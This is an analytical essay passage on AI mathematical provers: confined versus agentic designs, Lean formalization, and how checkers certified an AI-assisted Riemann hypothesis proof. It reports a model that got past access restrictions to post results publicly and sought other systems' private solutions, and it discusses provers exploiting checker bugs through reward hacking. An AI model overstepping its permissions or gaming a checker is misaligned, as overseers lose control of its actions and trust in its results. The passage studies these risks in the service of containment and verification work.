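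The agents followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument, so they did not have to find a new proof, and 106 of their files adapt earlier Lean work by people. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to formalize the theorem, says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, though a great deal about formalization. The result is therefore less informative than the work on the zeta function as a test of whether discovery requires an agent.

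It does come closer to testing whether the agents needed a particular kind of organisation. Several early attempts failed. According to *Prove2Me* (2026), by the Columbia University research group DAPLab, the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated one another's work. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, the group's platform for dividing a large proof into small ones. The platform keeps a graph of all the statements and shows agents which ones still need a proof. It also stores a plain-language description of each statement so that agents can find and reuse earlier results.

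This before-and-after comparison isn't controlled, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the early attempts used the same model and amount of computing. The early attempts also contributed about 7% of the final proof, excluding automatically generated lines. Still, the explanation is plausible, since no agent could consider 29,511 theorems at once.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* shows another use for many agents. Agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before others worked on it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that it should hold, but another calculated a specific case and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove the lemma. One agent could in principle have done both jobs, but a fresh reader is less likely to repeat the original mistake.

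The agents needed to work in parallel to finish in 11 days, because six billion tokens in that time is more than 6,000 per second. A single agent writing 100 tokens per second would have taken almost two years. It might also have lost track of what it was doing, but the failed attempts provide little evidence about this because they also involved several agents.

The agents needed only Lean, a shared record of statements and proofs, and a way to exchange messages about them, all of which developers could run on a closed network. People occasionally set priorities but wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the theorem.

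### When a research model exceeds its permissions

The greatest risk may come from the persistence that long projects require. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model wrote its argument in prose, and The Decoder notes that no Lean compiler checked the steps along the way.

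OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the same model took unauthorised actions during limited internal use. In one case, the model was told to train a small language model efficiently and share its results only within the company, but it got past restrictions on outside access and posted them on a public website. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem whose subject OpenAI does not name. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring that follows a whole run instead of judging each action separately, and later restored limited use.

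A model that had produced important mathematics also got around its restrictions, but there is no public evidence that it did so while doing mathematics. According to OpenAI, earlier models usually gave up when they met such restrictions, while this one kept trying. That persistence is valuable on a problem that takes days, but it may also get the model past barriers that stopped earlier models.

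The difference between a narrow interface and a guarded one therefore matters. AlphaProof can only propose tactics, so running longer only lets it try more of them. A model with a command line can do nearly anything a program can do, and its developers have to block each route out of the container. The simplest Nexus design shows that a general model can do research through an interface close to AlphaProof's, at least on some problems. Nobody has shown that a long run like the one on the zeta function could work through such a narrow interface.

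### Separating use from need

An experiment could measure how much a prover loses at each level of confinement. Researchers would fix the language model, the list of open problems and the budget for each problem, and change only what the model can do:

- write one long answer with no tools
- write many independent answers and submit them all to the checker
- revise a proof using Lean's error messages
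- run programs in a sealed container
- search an offline library
- delegate work to sub-agents
- use the open internet

*ProofEvolve* (2026) is a partial model for this. It compares several agent systems that prove theorems in Lean. Each system keeps its own search strategy, but all use the same underlying language model and have matched budgets. Because the problems come from competitions and all the systems are agents, the comparison cannot measure the value of wider access.

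Researchers should not choose problems for the experiment that one design has already solved, as happened in the Nexus comparison. They should include both questions with a large literature and obscure conjectures about sequences, because a library might help with only one kind. They should also use many problems. If one version solves nine of 353 problems and another solves six, the difference could easily be chance.

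Adamczewski's results suggest a way to estimate the cost of cutting a prover off from the internet. Success rates rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. If losing internet access lowered a prover's success rate by five points, its owner could expect to recover them by spending about three times as much, since the square root of ten is a little over three. That would be a modest price for keeping a powerful model off the network. The estimate fails if some problems are impossible without outside information, because the offline prover's success rate would then level off as spending increased, while the connected prover's kept rising.

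Even this experiment would leave out part of what research agents do. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes an "AI co-mathematician" that helps with a whole project, including forming ideas, searching the literature and building a theory. A system that has to decide which statements are worth proving would have more use for a library and colleagues than a prover that receives a finished statement, which may need nothing beyond Lean. A test made up of preset theorems cannot measure this difference.

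## What became of the systems after the contests

However well a confined prover works, its owner still has to find people with finished statements to prove. Gwern expected narrow tools to lose out to agents, while Drexler expected a lasting market for narrow services. Only two and a half years have passed since AlphaProof's silver-level result, but most of the evidence so far favours Gwern. Although AlphaProof's owner did not turn it into an agent, general agents took over most of the work it might have done.

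### Who got to use them

Google DeepMind released AlphaGeometry's code and trained model in January 2024. It released only the symbolic engine of AlphaGeometry 2, and outsiders could use AlphaProof only by invitation. In October 2025, Google's AI for Math Initiative offered five research institutes access to AlphaProof, Deep Think and AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms. *Nature* published the AlphaProof paper that November, along with a commentary called "Mathematicians put AI model AlphaProof to the test". AlphaProof has since served as an optional tool for the Gemini agents in AlphaProof Nexus.

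The general models reached the public much sooner. Within two weeks of announcing its gold-level result in July 2025, Google sold a faster version of Deep Think to its highest-paying subscribers and gave the original to a small group of mathematicians. In Google's tests, the faster version reached only bronze level on the same problems. OpenAI said at the time that it would not release a model with that much mathematical ability for several months. By January 2026, people were solving Erdős problems with GPT-5.2 Pro, an ordinary commercial product.

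ByteDance kept developing a separate Lean prover and published Seed-Prover 1.5, aimed at undergraduate mathematics, in December 2025.

### A research assistant without AlphaProof

Google DeepMind had a good opportunity to use AlphaProof in its next product for mathematicians. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes that product, which lets a mathematician direct a team of Gemini agents through a whole research project. One agent agrees on goals with the user and assigns each goal to another agent, which can call on helpers to search the literature, write programs or attempt proofs. Reviewer agents must then approve the written report.

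Deep Think attempts the difficult proofs. The software doesn't use AlphaProof and writes all its proofs in prose. Zheng and colleagues say that a formal prover would increase confidence in the results where existing libraries cover the subject, but they released the software to its first users without one.

One of those users, the mathematician Marc Lackenby, settled an open question about finite groups. A presentation describes a group by listing generators and the relations they satisfy. The three rotations of a triangle, for example, need one generator a and one relation, a³ = 1. Without that relation, all the powers of a are different and the group is infinite. If the presentation also lists a⁶ = 1, dropping either relation still leaves a finite group. The question was whether every finite group has a presentation in which dropping any relation would make the group infinite.

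The agents wrote a proof that the answer is yes, and a reviewer agent found a gap in it. Lackenby read the rejected proof, liked its strategy and saw how to fill the gap. A failed attempt by AlphaProof would have given him no argument to read. This is an advantage of prose for research, though it depends on the reader. Lackenby said the software works best when the user knows the area, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that other mathematicians found it less useful.

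The agent software also did much better than its underlying model on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished research-level problems. It answered 23 of 48 correctly (48%), compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, and the developers never saw them. But Epoch AI normally limits how many tokens a model can use, and this software had no such limit, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

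Zheng and colleagues give examples from another test where the tools clearly helped. On a question about tilings, the agents reduced the problem to a logical formula and ran a SAT solver on it, while Gemini without the agent software attempted a much harder theoretical argument. On another problem, the agents looked up the exact conditions of a theorem in the literature, while the other models applied theorems whose conditions didn't match. A prover confined to Lean could perhaps have used a solver, but it could not have looked up the theorem.

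The reviewers are the weak point, because an agent that can't repair a flawed proof sometimes keeps rewriting it until they no longer detect the flaw. Lean's kernel would reject the flawed proof however often the agent rewrote it, so there is still a technical reason for research agents to use formal proofs. The agents may not need a specialised prover to write these proofs, since the simplest Nexus design did without one.

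### Harmonic and Axiom

Two start-ups in Palo Alto have bet that a separate mathematical AI can become a business. Harmonic raised $120 million in November 2025 at a valuation of $1.45 billion, according to CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*. Axiom Math had about 20 employees when it raised $200 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion, according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). These valuations reflect what investors hope the companies will earn and are weak evidence that customers need a separate prover.

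Harmonic still describes its goal as "mathematical superintelligence", but since October 2026 it has sold Aristotle mainly as a way to check software and chip designs. Harmonic says its customers' AI agents write more code than people can review. On its product page, it illustrates the service with Heartbleed, a security flaw made public in 2014. An attacker could send a server a short message but claim it was longer, and the server would reply with the message and whatever was stored next to it in memory, sometimes including passwords.

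To rule out such a flaw, the customer supplies the program, written in C, and a requirement in plain English, such as "The response is never longer than the request." A compiler that uses no AI translates the program into Lean. A language model turns the requirement into a theorem about that program, and Aristotle searches for a proof. The customer gets back a proof with its assumptions, a counterexample to run on the program, or a note that Aristotle couldn't settle the question.

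Harmonic says Aristotle made LibTomMath, a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers, 31–38% faster and proved that the new version meets the same specification. It also says Aristotle found chip bugs for Tensordyne that appear only after 110,000 clock cycles. Harmonic also advertises a report from a user at DIII-D, an American fusion laboratory, that Aristotle rebuilt an algorithm from the laboratory's control software in four hours, using one research paper and a 254-word prompt, then verified the code's safety. EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026) traces that claim to an abstract from General Atomics, which runs DIII-D. These accounts come from the seller and its customers, and they don't show whether customers need a specialised product, because none compares Aristotle with a general model with access to Lean and the same budget.

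Aristotle is close to the narrow service Drexler had in mind. It takes in code and a requirement and returns a checked answer. But its limits are mainly on what it can do while running, not on what it has learned. Its 2025 version started from a large pretrained language model, and Harmonic doesn't name the model behind the current one. Its results can also have large physical effects if customers use them in chips and reactor controls. Harmonic offers to run Aristotle on a customer's own computers, but it markets this as a way to keep the customer's code private, not as a limit on what Aristotle knows about the world.

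Like Szegedy, Axiom's founder, Carina Hong, saw mathematics as a route to general reasoning from the start, so the company's recent interest in software is a smaller change than it might seem. In October 2025, VietTimes' *Thiếu nữ thiên tài Stanford bỏ học nghiên cứu sinh tiến sĩ* reported that she was promising a self-improving, superintelligent reasoning system that would begin as an AI mathematician. By December, Infobae's *Tiene 24 años, contrató genios de Meta la empresa de Zuckerberg* (2025) listed hardware and software verification, finance and cryptography among the system's intended uses.

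In March 2026 Axiom said its system, which had learned from mathematical proofs, also scored well on a standard test of code verification. The Indian Express calls this "transfer learning". It is less surprising than it sounds, because in Lean a theorem about a program is the same kind of object as a theorem about prime numbers. The result suggests that a mathematical prover can check software without much retraining, but it is not evidence of ability outside formal proof.

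Axiom has also built more of its own technology than most of its rivals. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that the company trained its own models for mathematics but does not say whether they began as general base models. In November 2026 Axiom announced that its agents had turned the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. People gave the agents a loose hierarchy, and the agents found many of their own tasks. Axiom wants the result to become a verified foundation for AI agents that write software and, later, do science.

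Another project from the same month suggests how specialised companies may come to depend on general models. According to Inc. Russia, the mathematician Levent Alpöge claimed to have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Nine days later Axiom, using the same method, claimed similar results for two large families of number systems, with about 1.33 million lines of Lean. The Lean proof takes three published theorems as axioms, and nobody had independently reviewed Axiom's work when it appeared. If the results hold up, a general model helped find the central idea, and a specialised company extended it and formalised the extension in Lean.

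### Verified software

Formal provers have found their main use outside mathematics in verified software. Writing a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification has become known as vericoding. Dafny, a programming language designed for this, lets an engineer specify a program that finds the larger of two numbers:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
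  ensures m == a || m == b
```

The first condition requires the result to be at least as large as both inputs, and the second requires it to be one of them. Without the second, a program that returned |a| + |b| would pass. The AI has to write the missing program, and Dafny checks it against both conditions.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested ordinary language models on thousands of such specifications. They succeeded on 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust with the verifier Verus, and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass most of the logical work to an automated solver, whereas in Lean the model usually has to write the proof itself. The three sets also contain different problems, so the percentages are not an exact comparison of the languages' difficulty. When models only had to add the hints the verifier needs to Dafny programs that people had already written, success rose from 68% to 96% in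 about a year.

General models achieved these rates, so a narrow use of proof doesn't necessarily create demand for a specialized prover. Harmonic's best prospects may be in harder work, such as large existing programs in C. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* is an early test of something similar. It uses the vericoding benchmark for breadth and adds Dalek Bench, where the AI has to complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing code repository. The AI can't treat each of these tasks in isolation, because it has to work with definitions that other people chose.

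All these tools require someone to specify exactly what the software should do. Experts told The Indian Express that this is harder in programming than in mathematics, especially for products like social media services. An engineer can require that a reply be no longer than the request, but it's hard to express "this news feed is good" as a theorem.

### ARIA gives up on a specialised system

The British government's research agency ARIA had planned to pay for a specialised AI for this kind of work. It began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 and set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. The "gatekeeper" was meant to let powerful AI control systems such as energy networks only if there was mathematical evidence that it would do so safely. In the first phase, ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on detailed proposals.

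ARIA cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before the final applications were due. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explains that every leading general model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now expected that many of the abilities he had wanted to fund would soon arrive "by default", which made a dedicated team much less valuable.

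ARIA moved the money to mathematical tools that general AI agents can use. Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would train their next models with these tools, because a trusted kernel requires a proof for every case and is harder to cheat than a set of software tests. ARIA's programme, which had planned to build a separate system, might therefore help make general models better at formal proof.

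Nora Ammann took over the programme in 2026. Another reason for the change, Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, is that an early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Its current budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*. Teams work in eight-week cycles, using AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team attacks what they build. The programme ends in 2027.

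ARIA is a particularly useful case because it had no product to sell and its original purpose was safety, yet it still decided that a separate system was a poor use of money. It cancelled the work before anyone had built the system, so the decision is evidence of what well-informed people expected rather than of how the system would have performed.

### Commerce or technical need

Gwern predicted that owners would tend to turn their tools into agents, and that confined tools would tend to lose ground to more agentic rivals. The second part has held up better. There is no sign that Google DeepMind turned AlphaProof into an agent by giving it, say, a command line and a network connection. It kept AlphaProof as a prover, let Gemini agents decide when to call it, and then built its next mathematical product without it. Confined tools seem to have lost ground, much as Gwern expected. Castelvecchi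 (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that many of the recent advances came from general-purpose models without special mathematical training.

Technical need partly explains the preference for agents. With literature search and computer experiments, the co-mathematician solved problems that Gemini failed to solve without them. But mathematicians who want help with a whole project want more than a proof, so their preference doesn't show that a confined prover would be worse at proving. The success of the simplest Nexus design, which was confined to one Lean file, also suggests that a confined prover may not be worse.

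I think cost explains more. Suppose a specialised prover costs £18 million to develop, the sum ARIA had set aside, and saves £50 per proof compared with a general model. It would have to produce 360,000 proofs to recover its cost, and if general models catch up within a year, it has only that year to do so. Developers may abandon a prover that works because they expect to get the same ability from a model that somebody else is paying for. This commercial pressure affects a public agency as much as a company.

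The proof checker is the narrow component that has lasted best. Nexus, Aristotle and Axiom's agents all use Lean, and ARIA wants to build better tools of the same kind. Drexler's view may therefore hold for checking proofs but not for producing them.

Harmonic and Axiom could still provide evidence against Gwern, but their survival alone wouldn't be enough, because a company might prosper by adapting someone else's general model and selling it with a good compiler and customer support. Stronger evidence would be a prover built without a general base model that stayed ahead of the best general agents for, say, five years, on new problems and at the same cost per proof. It would also count against him if customers who could afford either system kept choosing the separate prover for difficult work. A regulator or security agency might require a prover with no general training, which would create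 a market for limited learning, though there is no evidence of one so far.

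## Whether a proof checker makes an untrusted prover safe to rely on

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude, his employer Anthropic's general-purpose model. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no readable proof. Hindustan Times reports that he credited Claude with the crucial steps and conceded that his own account of them "might make zero sense". Anthropic also went public that week, which gave outsiders another reason to want an independent check.

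The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, although nobody, including Alpöge, understood the whole argument or had grounds to trust the model that had produced most of it. The communities were confident in the proof because of the proof checkers and some careful work around the checkers.

### Four criteria

The communities used four criteria that a post on the Xena Project blog had set out on 12 November, eight days before the proof appeared. The formal statement has to be correct, the library has to compile, the theorem the library proves has to be that statement, and the proof has to be valid. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site, reprints the communities' joint statement in full.

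Mathlib had contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, named `RiemannHypothesis`, for years. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Mathlib assigns it a value there, as it does for x/0. Excluding s = 1 keeps that arbitrary value from affecting the statement.

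A reader also needs to know that `riemannZeta` is the right function. The change that added the statement, mathlib's *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*, also added proofs that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1 and that it equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … whenever the real part of s is greater than 1. Only one function has both properties, because two differentiable complex functions that agree on part of a connected region agree on all of it. A reader who accepts those two theorems therefore doesn't have to study the definition. The project's developers later described the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so specialists had plenty of time to object to it.

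On the second criterion, Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors. Dozens of other people also compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof.

A Lean proof that compiles can still be invalid, because Lean source is itself a program and can interfere with the system that compiles it. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion opened by Rute (2025), collects examples. In 2023 Jannis Limperg wrote code that "proved" `False`, a statement from which anything follows, and Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms did not reveal the problem. A debugging option can switch off the kernel. Some of the proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were invalid because, in an old version of Lean, a failed search command could silently close a goal with `sorry`, which listing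 the axioms would have exposed. Sutherland ran the axiom-listing command on Alpöge's five main theorems and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

The third criterion guards against a theorem with a misleading name. A library could include its own trivially true definition, `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := True`, and then prove `RiemannHypothesis` in one step. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate challenge file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis with `sorry` in place of a proof. Two independent tools, Comparator and a mode of the checker con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in that file.

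Alpöge's library also proves a generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions. The joint statement certifies only the classical one.

### Several checkers and an inert file

To check that the finished proof was valid, people first exported it to a file of about 62 gigabytes. The file contains the proof objects that Lean's kernel checks, but not the tactics and other programs that built them. A checker reads the file as data and never executes it, so malicious code in the source cannot reach the checker.

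The checker could still have a bug. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents have become very effective at finding vulnerabilities, including in Lean's kernel. In August, his team published two accounts of kernel bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that some people wondered whether an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. He considers the worry theoretical because he has never seen an agent try this without being asked.

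The DeepSeek proofs are a reason not to dismiss the risk that a prover will exploit a fault in the checker. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the checker accepts, so a model can learn to do this without any plan to deceive. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* cautiously classes every unreviewed AI-generated proof as "malicious", regardless of intent.

The communities therefore ran several checkers.

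| Checker | How it differs from the others | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | The original, written in C++ | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | Written independently in Rust | Accepted the full export in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Follows the official kernel's design closely | Accepted every module, five of them after Sutherland raised its step limit |
| con-leche | Comes with a proof that it is consistent | Accepted the full export in just over 3 minutes |
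| con-ron | A Rust translation of con-leche | Named in the joint statement among the checkers used |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that shipped with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche did support it.

Suppose three checkers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a false proof. If their faults were unrelated, the chance of all three accepting it would be 1 in a billion. But every checker implements the same logic. If there were a 1 in 100,000 chance that this logic is inconsistent in a way the proof exploits, running more checkers would never bring the risk below that.

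Con-leche deals with this problem through a consistency proof, which shows that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a mathematical structure in which all the accepted statements hold. `False` holds in no structure, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it unless set theory is inconsistent. A compiler could still turn the verified program into a faulty one. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and used a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to be in both Lean's compiler and Rust's.

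Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's supervision, so one of the checkers that approved Claude's mathematics was also Claude's work. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would forbid this. A flaw in con-leche alone could not have let a false proof through, because the official kernel and nanoda also accepted the proof, and the official kernel had checked con-leche's consistency proof. But the extra assurance about Lean's logic depends partly on AI-written work. Sutherland also used Claude Code to run his checks, but he published the files and instructions so that others could repeat them.

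Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that the arrangement is less circular than it sounds because Lean's checker and Claude are very different programs. A language model works statistically, while the checker applies fixed rules literally. The four criteria require very little trust in the language model and a great deal in the checker.

### A certified proof that nobody fully understands

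According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft of a rival proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. They were still working through it after Alpöge's proof had passed its checks in a day. The comparison is a little unfair to Masullo because his draft was unfinished, but it shows how long even expert readers need to check a proof written in prose.

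Machine checking also made the proof much easier to shorten. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. They could cut freely because the checkers would reject any version missing something essential. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had finished checking the compact version by the next day and found no errors.

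The proof has taken longer to explain. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide by outside readers, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two better-understood steps. The estimate concerns a weighted sum over the primes up to a number y, minus its expected value. It shows that, over long ranges of y, suitable combinations of these differences never rise much above √y.

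A zero of the zeta function with real part 0.6 would make the sum swing by roughly y⁰·⁶. When y is 10²⁰, the swing is about 10¹², far above the √y value of 10¹⁰. The second step turns this conflict into a proof that no zero has a real part greater than 1/2. The third step uses the zeta function's symmetry, which pairs each remaining zero on one side of the line with one on the other, so none can lie to the left either.

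Outsiders understand the last two steps better than the first. In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, Holtz (2026) briefly derives the hypothesis from an estimate of this kind, but says she does not derive the arithmetic bound it needs. Rubinstein's prose account was still incomplete at 265 pages. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, that people prepared with a lot of help from AI. Nobody had fully reviewed either. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026).

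The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the problem, has not decided what to do. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* Under the institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018), a solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, wait at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians. Alpöge posted his files on his own website, and no journal had published a complete account by December 2026, so the two-year wait has probably not begun.

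The rules gave mathematicians time to find errors by reading. Machines have now done most of that checking, but general acceptance may also depend on whether people can explain why the hypothesis is true. Eugenia Cheng, writing in *The Observer*, compared the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, an achievement in helicopter technology but not in mountaineering. Her comparison is an objection to calling the proof mathematics, but anyone who only needs the hypothesis as a step in another proof can use it now.

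### Proving the wrong statement

The Riemann hypothesis is close to an ideal case for a proof checker. Its statement fits in a few lines, experts had examined those lines for years, and the people who wrote them had no connection with the proof. In Rute's discussion, Timothy Chow contrasts a famous conjecture with an obscure lemma in a preprint, for which an ordinary referee would find it very hard to tell whether the Lean and prose versions match.

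Even well-known collections contain problems that can be stated in more than one way. In November 2025 Harmonic's Aristotle proved a version of Erdős Problem 124, which asks when every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain bases. Thomas Bloom's Erdős Problems website records more than one form of the question. Aristotle's version counts 1 as a power of each base and turned out to have a short proof. A harder version excludes 1 and needs an extra condition, because if every base were a multiple of 3, every sum would be too. Lean correctly accepted Aristotle's proof, but that check could not show which version Erdős had meant. Similarly, AlphaProof Nexus first handled a real-number version of Ben Green's question that differed from the intended one.

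Errors that make a formal statement false are fairly easy to catch, because a good prover can disprove the statement. MechGeo exposed 14 faulty translations of olympiad geometry problems this way. Errors that make a statement too easy are more dangerous, because the resulting proof looks like a success. They can also be much more common among the solved statements than in the whole collection. Suppose a collection has 1,000 formal statements of open problems, and errors make 20 of them too easy. If a prover solves 15 of those and 10 of the other 980, then 15 of its 25 solutions are spurious, even though 98% of the statements were correct.

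People therefore have to review the statements behind any list of solved problems, as they did for Nexus's integer-sequence results but not for Adamczewski's.

The same kind of mistake can also occur in axioms. According to Root.cz, an independent check on 30 November confirmed that Axiom Math's extension of Alpöge's method compiles and uses exactly the three published theorems it declares as axioms. Someone still had to confirm that each formal axiom matches the theorem it cites. If an axiom is stronger than the published theorem, the final result has a gap that no kernel will detect.

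OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, also depends on its exact wording. The company announced in September 2026 that its agents had solved the Millennium problem about these equations, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company had formalised its results in Lean. Hindustan Times describes the result as a "forced" version, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force under certain conditions, so a reader has to check that the Lean statement includes those conditions.

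In the comments on that post, one reader thought a wrongly coded problem statement was more likely than a compiler bug, and presumed that somebody had checked the statement. The Riemann proof, by contrast, had a public certification. The Israeli newspaper Globes cites a BBC report that researchers have less confidence in OpenAI's proof than in Alpöge's. Globes also reports claims that OpenAI relied on earlier researchers' work more than it had acknowledged, a question of credit that a Lean certificate doesn't address.

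### Hundreds of manuscripts

People have to check any proof that nobody has formalised. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 all came with Lean proofs. In October, however, the company released 722 manuscripts, only some of which it had formalised. It warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web.

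If a specialist needed two days to check each manuscript, all 722 would take 1,444 working days, or about six years. Research papers often take much longer to check. OpenAI can produce manuscripts far faster than mathematicians can read them. A reader who finds a mistake on page 30 has still lost the time spent on the first 29 pages.

Some mathematicians have stopped accepting informal mathematics written by AI. In July 2026 one of them received a 12-page AI-written counterexample. He replied that he was not reading AI-generated informal mathematics and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later, the sender told him that another model had formalised all of it. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge on the fluid equations, held back one of his own results in September because its Lean verification had not finished.

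Rute remembers two occasions when outsiders proved theorems close to his field. Their proofs were unreadable, but mathematicians refereed them anyway. Referees can be that generous with two papers, but not with hundreds. If a proof is formal, a referee only has to read the theorem and its definitions, which still takes skill but is much less work.

### A sound theorem from an unbounded system

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) imagines an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing material to do it. Its proof could satisfy all four criteria, because an exported proof contains definitions, theorems and logical steps, but no record of what the prover did to find them.

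The real examples are milder. The OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture also posted results on a public website against instructions. If it had written its disproof in Lean, the kernel would still have accepted it. Alpöge's 17 million lines also don't show which tools Claude had or what else it did with them.

Checking also posed a small risk to the people doing it. Dozens of them compiled an enormous AI-written program that nobody had read in order to meet the second criterion. The inert export protected the checkers from malicious code, but it did not protect the computers that compiled the source. One careful group could compile the source in isolation and give everyone else the export. Sutherland's files now allow roughly this. De Moura reports that Lean's new command for rechecking a project runs in a sandbox by default.

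Getting a trustworthy result is therefore separate from building a bounded system. Claude is a general model trained on far more than mathematics, but its theorem deserves as much confidence as one from a prover trained only on axioms, because the same checkers accepted it. This strongly supports Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that people need not trust a proof's author. It also weakens a common reason for building a mathematics-only AI, since a general agent can also provide reliable proofs, as long as people check the statements.

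Checking a prover's proofs does not address the other reasons for confining it. Hobson wanted a prover with no information about people, and defenders of oracles want one with few ways to act. Understanding AI reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky compared Alpöge's announcement to a private company announcing "a million tons of 15% enriched uranium". He was worried about what a system able to find such a proof might do next. Checking the proof could not ease that worry, because a valid proof is better evidence of the system's ability than a disputed one.

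An owner could combine the two protections by running a general agent on a sealed computer and releasing only the export and the checkers' verdicts. This would resemble the last design in the oracle dialogue, where Alice suggests asking about the same hypothesis, except that people would keep the proof. But mathematicians want to know why the hypothesis is true, so they are already reading explanations that Claude and other models helped to write. Those explanations give a model far more room to influence its readers than a verdict does, and no kernel checks them. The mathematician who asked for Lean in July had earlier read an AI-written account of a proof and missed a mistake, found by another AI, in its description of a standard construction.

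## Whether mathematical results can do harm

A theorem can do harm even if a proof checker has verified it. The equation 3,233 = 53 × 61 is a theorem that Lean can check at once. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on a public number of the same kind, typically 617 digits long, and is secure only as long as nobody finds its two factors. If a prover output the factors of a bank's number, Lean could verify that equation too, and anyone who read it could work out the bank's private key.

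Even Alice's sealed box, which answers only yes or no and which Bob called useless, could reveal the factors if it were strong enough. A thief could use it to recover the smaller factor one binary digit at a time, in about 1,024 questions.

No published method can factor numbers of that size on existing computers, but people have already proved theorems that threatened encryption. In the 1990s Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor quickly (Quanta Magazine, *Thirty Years Later, a Speed Boost for Quantum Factoring*, 2023). In 1997 Ernst Kani published a theorem about gluing two elliptic curves together, a problem that he says "had nothing to do with cryptography" (Interesting Engineering, *Decades-old math theorem cracks US government encryption algorithm*). Twenty-five years later, two researchers in Leuven used the theorem to break SIKE, a proposed encryption scheme,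 in under an hour on one ordinary computer.

In 2026 AI systems began to produce results of this kind, mostly about lattices.

### How a lattice protects a message

A lattice is an infinite grid of regularly spaced points. Quanta Magazine's *Celebrated Cryptography Algorithm Gets an Upgrade* (2023) gives the example of the points reachable by adding and subtracting copies of the vectors (3, 2) and (1, 4). The shortest step between two points of this grid is the difference of those vectors, (2, −2). This step is easy to find by hand, but nobody knows a fast way to find a very short step in hundreds of dimensions, which is what breaking a cipher sometimes requires.

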